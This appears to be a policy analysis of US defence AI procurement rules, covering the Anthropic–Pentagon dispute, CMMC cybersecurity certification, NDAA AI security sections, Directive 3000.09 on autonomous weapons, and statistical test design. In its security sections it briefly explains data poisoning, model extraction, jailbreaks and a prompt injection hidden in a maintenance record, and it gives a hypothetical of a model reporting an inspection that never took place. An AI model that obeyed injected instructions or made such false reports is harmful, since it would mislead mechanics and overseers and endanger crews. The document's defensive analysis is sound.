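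Whether these broader powers cover a model's safeguards depends on what the government demands. It could demand the same Claude model without the contractual limits on use, and argue that this is an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. The regulations let a company reject orders for items it does not supply, or from buyers who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government on this demand.

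The government would have a weaker case if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It could argue that the Act covers retraining because the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts tend to be sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. In a similar dispute, a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a different law that gave it less explicit power over companies.

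Lawfare reported that the government apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week in favour of the designation, so no court ruled on these questions. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because to compel access to Claude, the government would have had to treat a product it was calling a security risk as essential to national defence. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, so any use after that requires a further extension.

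An untested power can still influence negotiations. A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order. In the inequality, this risk increases what a company loses by refusing, even if the government might eventually lose in court.

### When the buyer is strong or weak

The military has the most bargaining power before it has built a model into its systems, when several developers offer comparable models and at least one accepts the requirement. Its position is also stronger if the requirement is cheap to meet, or if the developer can use the same work to win other customers. For example, a security assessment that also reassures banks costs the developer less overall than one that only the Pentagon wants.

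The military has less bargaining power when it needs something only one company has. In May, Michael called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. A source told the BBC that Pentagon employees kept using Mythos models throughout the dispute. Developers also have more reason to refuse a requirement that would change the product they sell to everyone, unless they can build a separate version for the military.

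If all the leading developers insist on the same limit, the Pentagon cannot avoid it by changing supplier. It would have to accept the limit, use a weaker model or try to force a developer to comply. But developers compete for defence work and may not all insist on the limit for long.

Threatening a supplier may help the military win one negotiation but make later ones harder. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, warns that some companies may leave the federal market if selling there means giving up all conditions on use, while others may weaken their models' safeguards to stay eligible. If enough companies leave, the military will have fewer alternatives the next time a supplier refuses.

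## Security requirements: from supplier cybersecurity to AI systems

The Pentagon has worked with security requirements for longer than with the other three kinds of AI safety requirement. It has put cybersecurity terms into its suppliers' contracts for years, and in December 2025 Congress told it to extend them to AI. But the department still struggles to find out whether suppliers have met the cybersecurity terms they already agreed to.

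### The clause and the 110 controls

The basic contract term, DFARS clause 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information on their own computers and to report cyber incidents. Much of this information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information, such as the technical drawing of a part, that is not classified but that a law or policy restricts.

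Contractors that hold CUI have had to follow a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The version the Pentagon enforces, NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, has 110 requirements. They include technical measures, such as two-factor authentication and monitoring the network for intruders, and administrative ones, such as staff training and a written plan that describes each system and its protections.

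All 110 requirements concern the supplier's computers, premises and staff. A machine shop that makes a missile bracket must protect the bracket's drawing, but it could meet every requirement and still make a bracket that breaks under load.

### Why self-reporting failed

For about eight years, the Pentagon mostly took its suppliers' word that they complied. CSIS recounts that in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found all 10 in violation of the NIST standard. A company violates the standard whether it misses one control or fifty, and research contractors may not resemble other suppliers, such as machine shops. Even with these caveats, the result is poor for a standard that had been compulsory for five years.

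The older rules let a company list its missing controls in a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule for fixing them, and set few limits on what it could put off. A company that invested in every control had higher costs than a competitor that only claimed to have them, and neither had much reason to expect an inspection.

The government can punish false reports under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two affiliated aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged that the companies claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing they did not meet the cybersecurity terms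 in their contracts. They allegedly had no proper security plans for much of that time and did not fully implement required controls. From February 2023 they also allegedly stored engineering documents with a cloud service without making sure it met the required federal standard.

The government's allegations did not identify any break-in. A false claim of compliance is enough for the government to bring a case. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the cybersecurity vendor Hive Systems, draws the same lesson from settlements with MORSE Corp ($4.6 million) and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation ($875,000).

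The Act is a slow check on suppliers, though, and it depends partly on luck. The ILC settlement came almost nine years after the first alleged false claim. It was the largest so far under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). It followed a whistleblower's lawsuit, and a company may never face a case if its staff keep quiet.

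### How CMMC was supposed to work

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to catch these failures before it signs a contract. For most suppliers, the scheme adds only the need to prove that they have the security controls they were already required to have.

| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Assessor in the original plan | During the 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
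| 1 | Firms with non-public contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company itself, every year | No change |
| 2 | Firms with CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | For many, an accredited outside firm, every three years | The company itself, every three years |
| 3 | Firms on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Extra controls from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Officials may not require it |

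An outside assessor at Level 2 would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. A company that failed would pay no fine, but it could not win a contract that required the certificate. If it lacked only controls that the rules allow companies to complete later, it could get a conditional status and 180 days to put them in place. Level 1 has no such grace period. A Level 2 status lapses if the company misses its yearly confirmation of compliance.

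The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and finalised the new version in 2024. It began putting the scheme into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first requiring only self-assessments. Outside assessments were due to start on 10 November 2026 and Level 3 reviews a year later. The scheme would have covered all relevant contracts from November 2028.

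The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it had begun, along with all later milestones, and started a 60-day review, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Some offices had already written outside assessments into their solicitations and had to remove them. The rules for suppliers did not change on 10 November, and the pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about it at a House hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

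The security requirements still apply during the suspension, but the outside check does not. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, note that suppliers must still implement the 110 controls, may defer only a few of them, and must finish those within 180 days. The two lawyers think suppliers' legal risk may even increase, because companies must keep affirming their compliance without an outside assessor to catch honest mistakes first. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected companies. For the rest, it again relies on what suppliers report, though with tighter limits on unfinished work than before.

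### What the certificate costs, and who pays

Officials said the main reason for the pause was the burden on small firms. The Pentagon estimates that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 costs about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that goes to the assessment firm, and the rest covers preparation, documentation and staff time. The federal Small Business Administration puts total costs at up to about $594,000. At the November hearing, Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any fixes it needed to pass.

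These figures cover different costs. The Pentagon's estimate reasonably excludes the cost of implementing the controls, because contracts have required them since 2017. A company that hasn't fully implemented them may need new software, encryption, a separate network and security staff, which CSIS notes can cost more than the assessment.

So the pause is poorly suited to reducing the larger cost. It can save a small company at most about $102,000 on its first assessment, and probably less, since the company still has to assess itself and document the result. It saves nothing on the controls unless the company stops implementing them, which is the behaviour CMMC was supposed to detect. Industry comments collected by the Pentagon are consistent with this. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays a news investigation into internal summaries of 997 responses, which often mentioned software licences,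 specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needs protection. Some respondents also complained about assessment fees.

Small firms have good reason to complain about the timing of compliance costs. A company with a fixed-price contract has to guess these costs when it bids, and a newcomer may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before winning any work. Prime contractors make this worse when they demand Level 2 as a precaution from subcontractors that never handle CUI. Officials also mark too much information as CUI. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the hearing that a heat treatment specialist needs the engineering drawing to do its work, and that blacking out the sensitive parts would remove the manufacturing details.

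The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument for the pause. Smith (2026) reports in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 assessment firms were authorised in December 2025. If each contractor needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. The number of firms would presumably have grown with demand, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not shown that there would be enough assessors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recommended that the Pentagon work out how to deal with outside factors such as this, and the Pentagon agreed. Waivers would have let purchases continue, but GAO thought that relying on them would undermine the scheme's core purpose.

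The future of outside assessment is undecided. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that in July officials declined to rule out cancelling CMMC. By late October, the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term options, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other cybersecurity schemes, and a narrower restart of the second phase, but the department had not yet approved any of them. The Cyber AB, the non-profit organisation that accredits the assessment firms, told the Pentagon that nothing can replace third-party assessment. It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the inspector general's ten-out-of-ten finding is some evidence for its position.

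Meanwhile, many suppliers are continuing with CMMC. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, 78.2 percent of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer an assessor's survey probably care more about certification than most. But a prime contractor that worries about its own liability has good reason to keep asking for the certificate after the Pentagon has stopped.

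### What Section 1513 requires

Congress passed Section 1513, which orders an AI security framework that binds suppliers, seven months before the suspension. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires the framework to extend existing schemes, explicitly including CMMC, as far as feasible. It also allows the Secretary of Defense to "take other similar action" instead of amending the DFARS.

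The section covers any AI system that the department acquires, together with the components that go into developing and running it. These include:

- the source code
- the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that largely determine what a model does
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- the data used to develop it
- the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy

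This is a bigger change than it may look, because CMMC protects information that belongs to the government or that a company holds on the government's behalf. The weights of a commercial model that a developer trained before it had any defence contract probably fall outside CMMC, since they were not created for the government. Such a developer could hold a valid CMMC certificate for the network where it keeps Pentagon documents while storing the weights of the model it sells to the Pentagon on a badly protected server.

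The framework has to cover tampering, risks from staff, counterfeit parts, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It also has to cover data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns to misclassify something or acquires a hidden weakness. If the department writes all of this into contracts, suppliers will face rules on continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

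Congress wanted stricter requirements where theft or tampering could do more harm. The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers would most like to steal. The top tier must give these systems protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that includes the government's computers for intelligence work and military command. That is far more demanding than the 110 controls, which NIST wrote for unclassified information.

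The section also requires the department to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. As far as practicable, the department must fit each rule to what a company does, so a cloud host and a model developer need not meet the same requirements. An official who prefers light rules can point out that Congress told the department to consider delay. But that wouldn't justify having no rules, because the department must develop the framework and impose it on suppliers.

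Section 1513 covers companies that have "a contract or other agreement" with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. "Other agreement" should include the other transactions through which the department first signed up the leading developers. But there is a gap for developers that reach the military only through a cloud host. They have no agreement with the department, so the rules would bind them only through flow-down, subject to the limits that apply to commercial subcontracts.

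### Section 1512 and the deadlines

The neighbouring section, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), governs the department's own use of AI and requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. Its list of threats is more specific to AI than the one in Section 1513. It includes malicious code hidden in a model file, copying a model by questioning it many times (model extraction), and prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards (jailbreaks). The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

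The act became law on 18 December 2025, which produced three dates:

| Document | Section | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Status update to Congress on the supplier framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on the department's AI security practices | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |

The framework, which matters most to suppliers, has no deadline, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. Congress can therefore only press for it through the status update and the timeline that the framework must contain. Both the update and the August report go to congressional committees, but neither section requires the department to publish them, so suppliers may have little warning of what is coming.

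CMMC took about six years to get from its announcement to its first contracts. At the same pace, AI security terms based on Section 1513 would reach contracts at the end of 2031, when the models Congress had in mind will be long out of date. The department could move faster by borrowing from National Security Agency guidance. In Section 6601 of the same act, Congress told the agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

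### Does CMMC stretch to AI?

Congress told the department to build on CMMC, but the department has since suspended the scheme's main check. If it extended CMMC in this form, developers would assess their own protection of model weights. Self-assessment did not work well for suppliers guarding technical drawings, and it seems a poor way to protect weights that foreign intelligence services would go to great lengths to steal.

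However, the problems that stopped CMMC are much smaller for the leading AI developers. The Pentagon had about 80,000 suppliers to certify at Level 2, whereas in May 2026 it announced classified-network deals with eight technology companies. Government assessors of the kind planned for Level 3 could plausibly visit all of the leading developers. The price of an assessment would also be small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The greater burden would be on its research, because tight control of the weights means that fewer researchers can work with them directly and that each experiment may take longer. This is presumably the kind of delay that Congress wanted the department to weigh.

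Small AI firms would face the same risk of excessive security requirements as other small suppliers. A ten-person start-up that adapts a freely available model to interpret sonar data may hold weights that are not worth stealing, because anyone can download most of what went into them. A risk-based framework should set light requirements for such a firm. But prime contractors already demand Level 2 from firms that do not need it, and they could easily do the same with an AI certificate.

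Deciding what to protect is simpler for weights than for CUI, because a developer knows which files they are and nobody has to mark them. It is harder for training data, much of which may be text from public websites that an attacker has no need to steal. The concern with that data is that someone may have altered it, so a sensible rule would require the developer to record where it came from and check it for tampering, but not to keep it secret. Applying the 110 controls to every component on Congress's list would mean spending a lot of money to protect copies of public web pages.

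Separation is also harder for AI developers. A machine shop can keep its defence drawings in one protected part of its network without securing the rest to the same standard. A developer that sells the same model to everybody has copies of the weights on every server that runs the model for civilian customers, and an attacker can steal them from any of those servers. The developer must either protect every copy to the military's standard or build a separate version for the military, which would leave the civilian weights as exposed as before.

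### What security controls can and cannot catch

Security controls would substantially protect the tool in the earlier example, which reads aircraft maintenance records. If the developer restricts access to the weights and monitors for unusually large transfers, the weights will be harder to steal. If the developer also computes a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, the military can compare it with the fingerprint of the copy it receives to detect any changes made along the way. However, an employee with legitimate access could still steal the weights, and a matching fingerprint confirms only that the file is the one the developer meant to send.

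Security controls help less against poisoned data. A developer can protect its own data store from intruders, but an attacker can plant false maintenance manuals on public websites for the developer to collect as training data. The developer would have to screen the data or test the trained model, and well-hidden poisoning might escape both checks.

Some attacks come in through the model's ordinary input. In a prompt injection, which Section 1512 also lists, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read, such as a line in a maintenance record telling it to report every part as sound. The person who uploads the record and the model that reads it both have permission to do so, so two-factor authentication does not stop the attack. The defence has to come from the model's training or from limits on what the tool can do with the model's answer, and CMMC assessors examine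 neither.

Finally, the model may go wrong with no attacker involved. For example, it might report an inspection that never took place, leading a mechanic to leave a worn part in the aircraft. This can happen even when the developer has all 110 controls in place and an accurate self-assessment on file, and nobody has tampered with the weights. The fingerprint check would confirm that the military received exactly the model the developer trained, including the fault. Tight control of the weights can even make such a fault harder to find if it keeps out independent testers who need to examine the model closely.

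## Testing and human-control requirements

Militaries need testing to find a fault like the invented inspection, and a person who can step in to limit the harm. The US Department of Defense's most detailed rules on both are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like most of the department's rules, the directive binds a drone maker only through the terms of a contract.

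### The demands of Directive 3000.09

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander could arguably satisfy it by choosing the area, time and type of target, then releasing a weapon that finds the targets itself. But the directive requires the weapon to finish the attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give them a clear way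 to switch functions on and off.

The directive requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system as specified and that the specification suits the job. If a weapon changes after its first operational trials, the military services must test the changes too.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. A language model that drafts target lists for a headquarters is probably not covered, even if officers act on them within the hour.

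### From policy to specification

The office that runs a weapons programme carries out the directive by writing technical specifications and test plans. The contract terms below are invented to show the kind of work a supplier could have to do.

| The directive's demand | A possible contract term | The supplier's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the attack within the intended area, or stop | The drone aborts within two seconds of leaving its assigned area | Build the boundary check and show that it works when satellite navigation fails |
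| Controls that trained operators readily understand | 19 of 20 trained operators abort correctly at the first attempt | Run user trials and redesign the screen if operators fail |
| Data that staff can audit | The system stores every image behind a target choice for 90 days | Add logging and storage, and give the buyer a way to read the files |
| New tests after changes | No software update without the buyer's approval and a repeat of agreed tests | Keep the old version running and budget for retesting |

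Whoever writes the middle column makes most of the safety decisions. A term such as "the operator shall have suitable controls" might formally comply with the directive while leaving the supplier free to build almost anything. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring the department's research and AI offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for its AI principles. Officials can also cite Military Standard 882E, the department's established method for finding and reducing hazards in general.

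The Pentagon does not always turn its AI principles into project requirements. GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Suppliers work from a project's requirements, so those on the four unaligned projects may have had no contractual reason to follow the tenets.

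The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which has less authority than a directive. Even so, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, so they had a basis for writing requirements.

An internal rule is easier to translate into contract terms when it specifies what the contract must contain. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Pentagon teams writing proprietary software may use only approved AI services. The provider of an approved service must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and it must let officials audit the service's use. The instruction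 binds only the department, but an AI company that refuses these terms loses the business. Programme offices do not have to work out what the rule means for suppliers.

### Senior approval and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Officials can therefore reject a weapon even after its supplier has spent years on it and it has passed every test in the contract.

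The directive does not require this review for defences that shoot down incoming missiles or drones around bases, ships and vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them. This exemption makes sense because a crew facing dozens of missiles at once cannot approve each shot. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and whether a weapon qualifies depends on how the department *intends* to use it.

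Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires operators to choose the targets. The supplier might deliver the same software in either case, with a different operating manual. A buyer that wanted a firmer guarantee could require the supplier to remove the autonomous mode.

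Officials must also approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. It is hard to decide when a retrained AI model is substantially different, because its behaviour may have changed in ways that only new tests would reveal, even if its code is the same.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the department applies these requirements. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass through a legal review.

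### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one suppliers can consult.

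Both sides of the argument over testing can cite the memorandum. Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. But he also required "rigorous" testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

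It also tells agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers, because a developer could no longer quietly replace the model they had tested with a newer one.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update to the directive could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked about safeguards in case the new text shortened testing or limited human judgment. One of his six questions was how the directive would prevent AI-enabled weapons from firing on US troops, according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026).

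The Pentagon had already changed its thinking about human control in new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, which it approved in April but did not publish. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News, says the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

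Doctrine does not bind suppliers, but it affects what the services want to buy. If doctrine calls for an officer to initiate each strike, the supplier has to build a way for the officer to confirm the target. If the officer monitors the weapons instead, the supplier has to build alerts and a fast override, and someone has to decide how many weapons one person can watch at once.

### Proving a failure rate below 1 percent

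Suppose a contract requires a target-recognition tool to fail in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The buyer cannot observe the tool's true failure rate. It can only design a test that a tool below the standard would be unlikely to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95 percent confidence, the buyer wants that chance to be no more than 5 percent:

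**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1**

The tool therefore has to complete 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the permitted failure rate gives a quick estimate, which is 300 here. A limit of 0.1 percent would require 2,995 trials.

A tool that meets the requirement can still easily fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted maximum, a tool has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it could fail only about once in 5,800 cases. The buyer could allow one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, and keep the same confidence. With two failures allowed, the 0.5 percent tool would pass about 39 percent of the time. Suppliers therefore have a legitimate interest in more testing, and the two sides should settle the number of trials before they agree on the price.

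The cost of testing depends on the type of trial. Showing the tool 299 stored photographs costs little beyond the labour of checking its answers, while 299 trials that each destroy a $100,000 drone cost about $30 million. Simulation is cheaper than flying drones, but performance in a simulator may differ from performance in the field.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. If a tester takes 299 frames from one video of one tank, a tool that recognises the tank in the first frame will probably recognise it in the rest, so the test provides little evidence about other tanks.

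Above all, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. A tool might fail in 0.1 percent of cases in clear weather and 10 percent in fog. If all 299 trials take place in clear weather, it has a 74 percent chance of passing. If a tenth of its real work is in fog, its overall failure rate is about 1.1 percent, above the limit, and a unit working in fog will see it fail about one time in ten. To show that the rate is below 1 percent in each of five conditions, such as daylight, darkness, fog, snow and smoke, the supplier needs 299 trials without a failure in each, or 1,495 in all.

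No list of conditions can include everything an enemy might do to defeat the tool. An enemy who learns that the tool relies on the shape of a vehicle's turret, for example, can cover the turret. The directive therefore calls for tests against adaptive opponents, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

The contract also has to define what counts as a failure. Suppose the tool examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Even if it finds every launcher, it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven will be correct. An operator who must confirm so many alerts may start to approve or dismiss them by habit. A human-control requirement therefore needs its own test, in which real operators use the tool at the speed they would face in combat.

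### Section 1533 and Britain's JSP 936

Many offices that buy AI lack the statisticians to write a test like this into a contract. If each office invents its own method, a developer may have to test the same model several times for different customers. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act addresses this by requiring a department-wide team to assess AI models. The department must set up the team by 1 June 2026, have an assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and assess its major AI systems by the start of 2028.

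Section 1533 covers far more than weapons, so it could apply to the maintenance tool from the earlier example. It places no direct duty on suppliers. But a developer will have new work if the framework calls for evidence that only the developer has, such as records of training or earlier test results, and officials then ask for it in a contract.

In early December 2026, the framework was not due for another six months, so suppliers could not yet plan around it. The White House memorandum set an earlier deadline, 3 October, for the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials must review these methods before publication and may keep some classified, which would make it harder for companies to design for them.

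Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the schedule. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts in the group that helps programmes follow its responsible-AI guidelines. KJZZ reports that only three were filled in February 2026, and that GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Section 1533 assigns its work to a separate team, but that team will need people with the same skills.

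Britain's Ministry of Defence published department-wide rules for AI in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover systems ranging from weapons to office software, and apply from planning through training, testing and use to retirement. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how it applies the rules, and project teams must assess both ethical and technical risks.

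JSP 936 also binds the ministry's own people, so it reaches suppliers through contract terms, as Directive 3000.09 does. But the British approach makes the supplier responsible for more of the safety argument. Defence Standard 00-056, which the ministry writes into contracts, can require a supplier to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The supplier of the target-recognition tool would have to explain why 299 clear-weather trials support its use in fog, or tell the military not to use it there.

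An American supplier faces the most specific requirements if it builds a weapon. If it sells general-purpose AI, it faces few requirements beyond those in its contract. A British supplier can expect questions about either kind of product under JSP 936, but how demanding they are will depend on the project team, because much of the document calls for judgment about what is proportionate.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

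Congress may soon give parts of Directive 3000.09 the force of law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and lists what a weapon needs to satisfy it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise the system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A contracting officer could copy much of this list into a specification.

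The draft would also write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

The House committee would extend the directive to mission planning, which could bring in some of the software that the present text leaves out. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the House bill would also limit the use of certain standard clauses in purchases of commercial products. If both provisions became law, officials would have a broader duty to control AI planning software and possibly fewer ways to pass that duty on to the companies that sell it.

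The two chambers also differ over who should run autonomous weapons. Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command could test new weapons quickly with the troops who will use them, but it would also be judging equipment that it badly wants to field, which is the usual argument for having an independent office run the tests. Support in Congress for a new command looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

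None of these provisions was law at that point. The House had passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and on 28 November Congress was still negotiating the final version (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). Negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber supports.

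### Shaping design before delivery

The best argument for using purchases to govern military AI is that a buyer can set its requirements before engineers make key decisions about a system. In her Lieber Institute article, Allenhöfer points out that engineers settle the architecture, training data, test methods and arrangements for human oversight early in development, and that changing them later is often difficult and expensive.

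For example, if the buyer asks at the start for the image log in the table, the supplier can choose a processor and storage system that can handle the extra data. But if a military lawyer asks for it after 500 drones have left the factory, the supplier may have to replace hardware in all of them. Allenhöfer also wants lawyers, ethics specialists and engineers to review the design together at fixed points in development, and to take unresolved conflicts to senior managers before work continues.

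Her argument is strongest for products that companies develop for the military. When the department buys a ready-made commercial model, it can mainly choose between competing models and influence the software around the model and the instructions it receives. Allenhöfer adds that, for any product, companies will pay for careful design only if governments consistently reward it. If buyers judge bids mainly on cost, delivery dates and technical performance, a careful company can lose to a faster one.

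The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mostly rewards speed. It calls for "any lawful use" contract terms and directs officials to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas that include testing and certification. It also calls for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. This is a primary criterion for future model purchases, so a developer that asked for another month of tests would score worse.

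Hegseth's "barrier removal" team can also waive the directive's requirements, unless a statute imposes them too. The Senate draft would stop the team from waiving the senior review and the test criteria.

### The dispute over testing capacity

Even when a requirement isn't waived, someone has to check the supplier's results. For major weapons, much of that work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans and judges whether a system works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying it did redundant work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would meanwhile make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against opponents who adapt.

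As supporters of the cuts can point out, the military services and the department's research office also run tests, and the central office mostly supervises them. Having two offices check the same test plan may well waste time. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want good results, and so does the supplier. With fewer outside reviewers, it is more likely that nobody will ask questions such as whether the tool was tested in fog.

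The shrinking purchasing workforce adds to the problem, because experienced buyers remember which promises suppliers broke, and the department does not reliably record such lessons. Its officials told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons from AI purchases because departmental policy did not require anyone to collect them.

### The cost of waiting

The Pentagon replies that slow purchasing can also get people killed. If drones attack a base every week, each month that officials spend on paperwork for a counter-drone system leaves the troops there less protected. The White House memorandum adds that competitors are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The January strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

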